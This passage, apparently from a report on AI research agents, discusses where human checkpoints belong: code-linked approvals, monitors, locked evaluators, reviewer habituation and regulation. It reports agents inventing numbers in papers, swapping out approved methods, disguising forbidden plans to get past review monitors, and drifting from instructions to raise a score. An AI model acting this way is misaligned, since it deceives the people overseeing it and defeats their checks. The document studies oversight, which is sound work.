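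Software can do some of the checking. AutoResearchClaw blocks a paper if a number in its main sections doesn't match the experiment records. When the researchers removed this check from the fully automatic version, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained numbers that were not in the records. With the check, a reviewer can spend less time looking for invented numbers and more time judging whether the experiment answers the question.

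### Tying approval to the code

After a person approves a plan, the agent may still build something different. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), an agent for analysing complex data showed scientists a checklist of its steps that they could inspect and adjust before it acted. This made the scientists more willing to rely on it. But a checklist would not have prevented this in the project that lost its tree search, because the plan there was clear and the coding agent replaced the method later.

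In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues dealt with this by linking each approval to a particular version of the code:

1. Before training a model, the agent writes a short paper about its method, with no results. It explains the motivation, the data, the loss function and the training settings, and cites at least five earlier works.
2. A monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden sources of data.
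3. Another monitor compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the paper leaves out something that a reader would need to reproduce the run.
4. The approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the agent has to apply again, and the evaluator will not score a method without approval.
5. The system freezes the paper before any results exist and later publishes it unchanged alongside the score.

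The fourth step closes the gap that FARS left between the approved plan and the finished experiment. The last step stops an agent from inventing a reason for its method after seeing that it worked.

In this system, Claude models give the approvals, not people. The agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them, and the papers are partly meant to help a person understand the ones that matter. The developer of the plant app could read the description of the winning method in a few minutes and have some assurance that the code matches it, but not full assurance, because agents sometimes tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get past the review. As with FARS, the plan came from an agent, so the developer would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

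### A locked evaluator and a complete log

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2026) describes a design that leaves the agent alone during the search and makes the search easy to examine afterwards. The design adapts Karpathy's loop. The agent may edit only one script, and software can detect a change to any other file and record the attempt as a failure. The log keeps every experiment, including the discarded ones, along with the code that produced it. After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on data that was not on the computer during the search.

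Shin tested this on forecasts of euro area economic growth from 23 professional forecasters. Such forecasts are usually combined by taking a simple average, which is hard to beat. An earlier method drops some forecasters and moves the remaining forecasters' weights closer to equal, but someone must choose its two settings. Shin asked the agent for a rule that would choose them using only past data. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. In this table, a figure below 1 means a smaller typical error than the simple average.

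| Search | Error on the search data | Error on later data | What the agent ended up building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | A method that favours consistently useful forecasters and weights them by performance |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | A new combination based on rankings, with a correction for bias |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | A tuned relative of the original method, blended with another |

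All three runs began with the assigned problem and moved away from it as improvements became harder to find. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and did worst on the later data, while Run 2 largely abandoned it and did best. So testing on new data can expose a lucky result, but it doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem the researcher set. Shin could tell from the log, which showed when each search changed direction and where it went.

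The brief was partly to blame because it told the agent not to combine the method with others, but also encouraged it to combine near-misses and try more radical ideas if progress stalled. Shin points out that software can enforce the ban on editing other files, but a rule about which methods to use is only a written instruction, and an agent may trade it off against a better score.

The later data cover only 36 quarters, and none of the runs was significantly better than the simple average. The data may also not have been entirely new to the language model, which could have learned something about those years in training. Someone who just wanted good forecasts would probably still be pleased with Run 2, but someone who needed a rule for the original method would have to start again, because the human check came only at the end.

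Judging by the log, an earlier check would probably have been most useful when the score stopped improving, closer to the point where the agent began to look for other ways to raise it. The first experiments stayed close to the brief, so a review after the first hour might have found nothing wrong. People also stepped in when progress stalled during the ten-week architecture search, but to get the agent moving again.

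### When is a gate worth its cost?

Chandran and colleagues suggest placing gates according to the cost of a failed experiment. One of their two systems at Amazon cost about 760 times as much per experiment as the other. In the expensive system, an agent called the Code Fixer reads each script before it runs and rewrites faulty parts. On its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have run a job meant for eight graphics cards on a single card for more than ten hours. The cheaper system let experiments fail and automatically restored the previous version.

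A rough calculation supports the rule. About 18% of experiments in the expensive system failed for technical reasons. If a gate caught half of these failures, it would save an average of 81 minutes on a 15-hour experiment, but less than three minutes on a 30-minute experiment with the same failure rate. A ten-minute check would therefore be worthwhile only for the longer experiment, assuming that an hour of checking costs about as much as an hour of computing.

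Chandran and colleagues describe this as an observation from two systems, not a proven principle. It also concerns wasted computing time, and a missed drift from the person's intent can do much more harm than wasting the experiment in which it happened. The pipeline might assemble the plant photographs in only a few minutes, but if it leaves out the poisonous species, every later experiment will omit them too, without crashing. A check on the test set would be worth the developer's time however little computing time that stage used.

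Amazon's Code Fixer worked better than an earlier version of the gate because it made the corrections itself. The earlier version used a reviewing agent that described problems for the first agent to fix. The reviewer returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row, and the first agent reintroduced the same forbidden operation six times. An agent could also ignore or misread a human reviewer's comments.

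People had a larger role between runs of the cheap system, which assigns codes to books. The agent first nearly doubled its main score, to 0.691, without help. People then moved to a larger dataset and added the measure of genre consistency, and the score stayed about the same. When they next limited the system to information about the books' content, the score fell to 0.633. Adding customer behaviour data raised it to 0.735, the best result.

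The score dropped after one of the human interventions, partly because the genre measure had stopped the agent from raising the score with ever larger codebooks. A checkpoint that closes off a way of gaming the score can lower the score, so comparing scores before and after is a poor test of whether the checkpoint worked.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

All these designs need somebody who pays attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong.

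Agents add further difficulties because their users have to pursue their own goal while judging each proposed action, often from long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to make these records informative without overwhelming the reader. After many requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they see it before forming their own view. If they rarely do the underlying work, they gradually lose the skill to judge it, or never acquire it.

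Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more output like that.

The best measurements come from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they completed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews.

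The agents may have written better code over time, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. Yu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But better agents would also raise approval only for agent-written code, so that comparison can't separate habit from improvement. The study did not measure code quality directly, and Yu and colleagues accept that they can't show what caused the change.

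Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one. Yu and colleagues think submissions were waiting longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. The data record only when each review arrived, so the reading time is unknown.

In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 63% required an approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action. But 51% said they had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking agent code, and 55% said they had trouble reviewing large changes. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests. Many developers therefore depend on a human check that they find difficult to do.

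Scientists don't check every answer either. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise, which is a sensible way to divide limited attention. The messages don't show what they checked outside ChatGPT.

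*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers' attention can decline long before any particular failure gets through, a problem it calls "oversight saturation." This makes the decline easy to overlook. A checkpoint that adapts to its reviewer could make the problem worse. AutoResearchClaw can be set to pause a run when the system is uncertain, but it pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually approves. If those approvals come from habit, the researcher will get fewer and fewer chances to catch a mistake.

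### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which change the approval step. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. The system could also batch related actions instead of interrupting reviewers for each one, and leave anything that doesn't need judgement to software.

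Other remedies are organisational. Reviewers could take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could stop rewarding reviewers for speed and make sure that whoever approves a result doesn't benefit from it. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, and suggest a second look whenever one person has approved a long series of submissions. Someone who launches a pipeline alone can take breaks but can't hand over to a colleague, and usually wants the run to succeed.

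Another remedy is to hide known errors in the agent's work and see how many the reviewer finds. This would replace the guess in the five-stage example with a measurement. If the plant developer asks a friend to hide 20 errors in a set of results and finds 10 of them, the catch rate is about half, although with so few errors it could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The test covers only errors the friend thought of, and the developer may be more alert than usual if they know about the test.

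Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has disadvantages. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. The measurements are also open to Goodhart's law, because a reviewer whose employer tracks review times can leave the page open without reading it. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems stop them from relying too much on AI.

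One objection to the whole argument is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first reply is stronger. Rapid change makes adaptation harder, but it could also make some of today's errors disappear before anyone learns to look for them.

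Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Evidence from Luo and colleagues partly fits this view. Logs greatly improved an automated auditor's accuracy, but that auditor read everything it received. Mitchell and colleagues call for tests of their remedies with agents. Until such tests exist, the remedies are reasonable proposals, many of them borrowed from research on other kinds of automation.

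### What scientists want to keep

Where to put a checkpoint also depends on which parts of the work a person cares about. Ai2, a research institute that develops open AI models and tools for science, reported on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). It grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

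Besides a correct answer, many of them wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. These concerns are largely about whether the agent respected their intent, and a final score doesn't measure them. Ai2 proposes tests for each, such as checking whether a literature-review agent overlooks contradictory evidence, but it has yet to develop these tests with scientists.

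The scientists disagreed about which research tasks to automate. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee might learn more from doing it themselves. A fixed set of checkpoints would therefore suit some of these scientists badly. Ai2 describes the study as exploratory, and its 17 participants, drawn from an existing network, can't represent scientists in general.

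One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something close to this for reviewers, for a similar reason. A scientist who never learned a method can't judge whether an agent used it properly.

Some AI safety researchers want to make guiding research agents its own field of study. They distinguish work with a clear end point, such as raising a known score, from exploratory work, in which a researcher follows a promising direction without knowing where it leads. For exploratory work, a reviewer needs to see which branches the agents abandoned, because one early mistake can undermine all the work that depends on it. If a checkpoint lists possible next steps, the reviewer may choose one even when they would have had a better idea on their own, so it might help to put the space for their own suggestion at the top.

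Critics of this agenda say that tools designed around the weaknesses of current models will soon be out of date, and that agents with good judgement would not need them. Some also argue that leaving the original goal after finding something more important can be the whole point of research. Run 2 at the Philadelphia Fed could be an example. But whether the new question matters more depends on what the researcher wants, so a good place for a checkpoint is when an agent proposes to change the question.

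### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice problems, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

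The duty covers few research pipelines. The Act excludes AI systems that exist only for scientific research and development. It also generally excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. The week-long search for a plant classifier would therefore fall outside Article 14, and the finished app probably would too, because identifying garden plants is not on the list of high-risk uses.

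The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the start to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Leading AI companies have written their own rules about automated AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model helps the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links stronger security to models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. These thresholds depend on what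 a model can do, and the team that launches a particular run still decides when a person should look at it.
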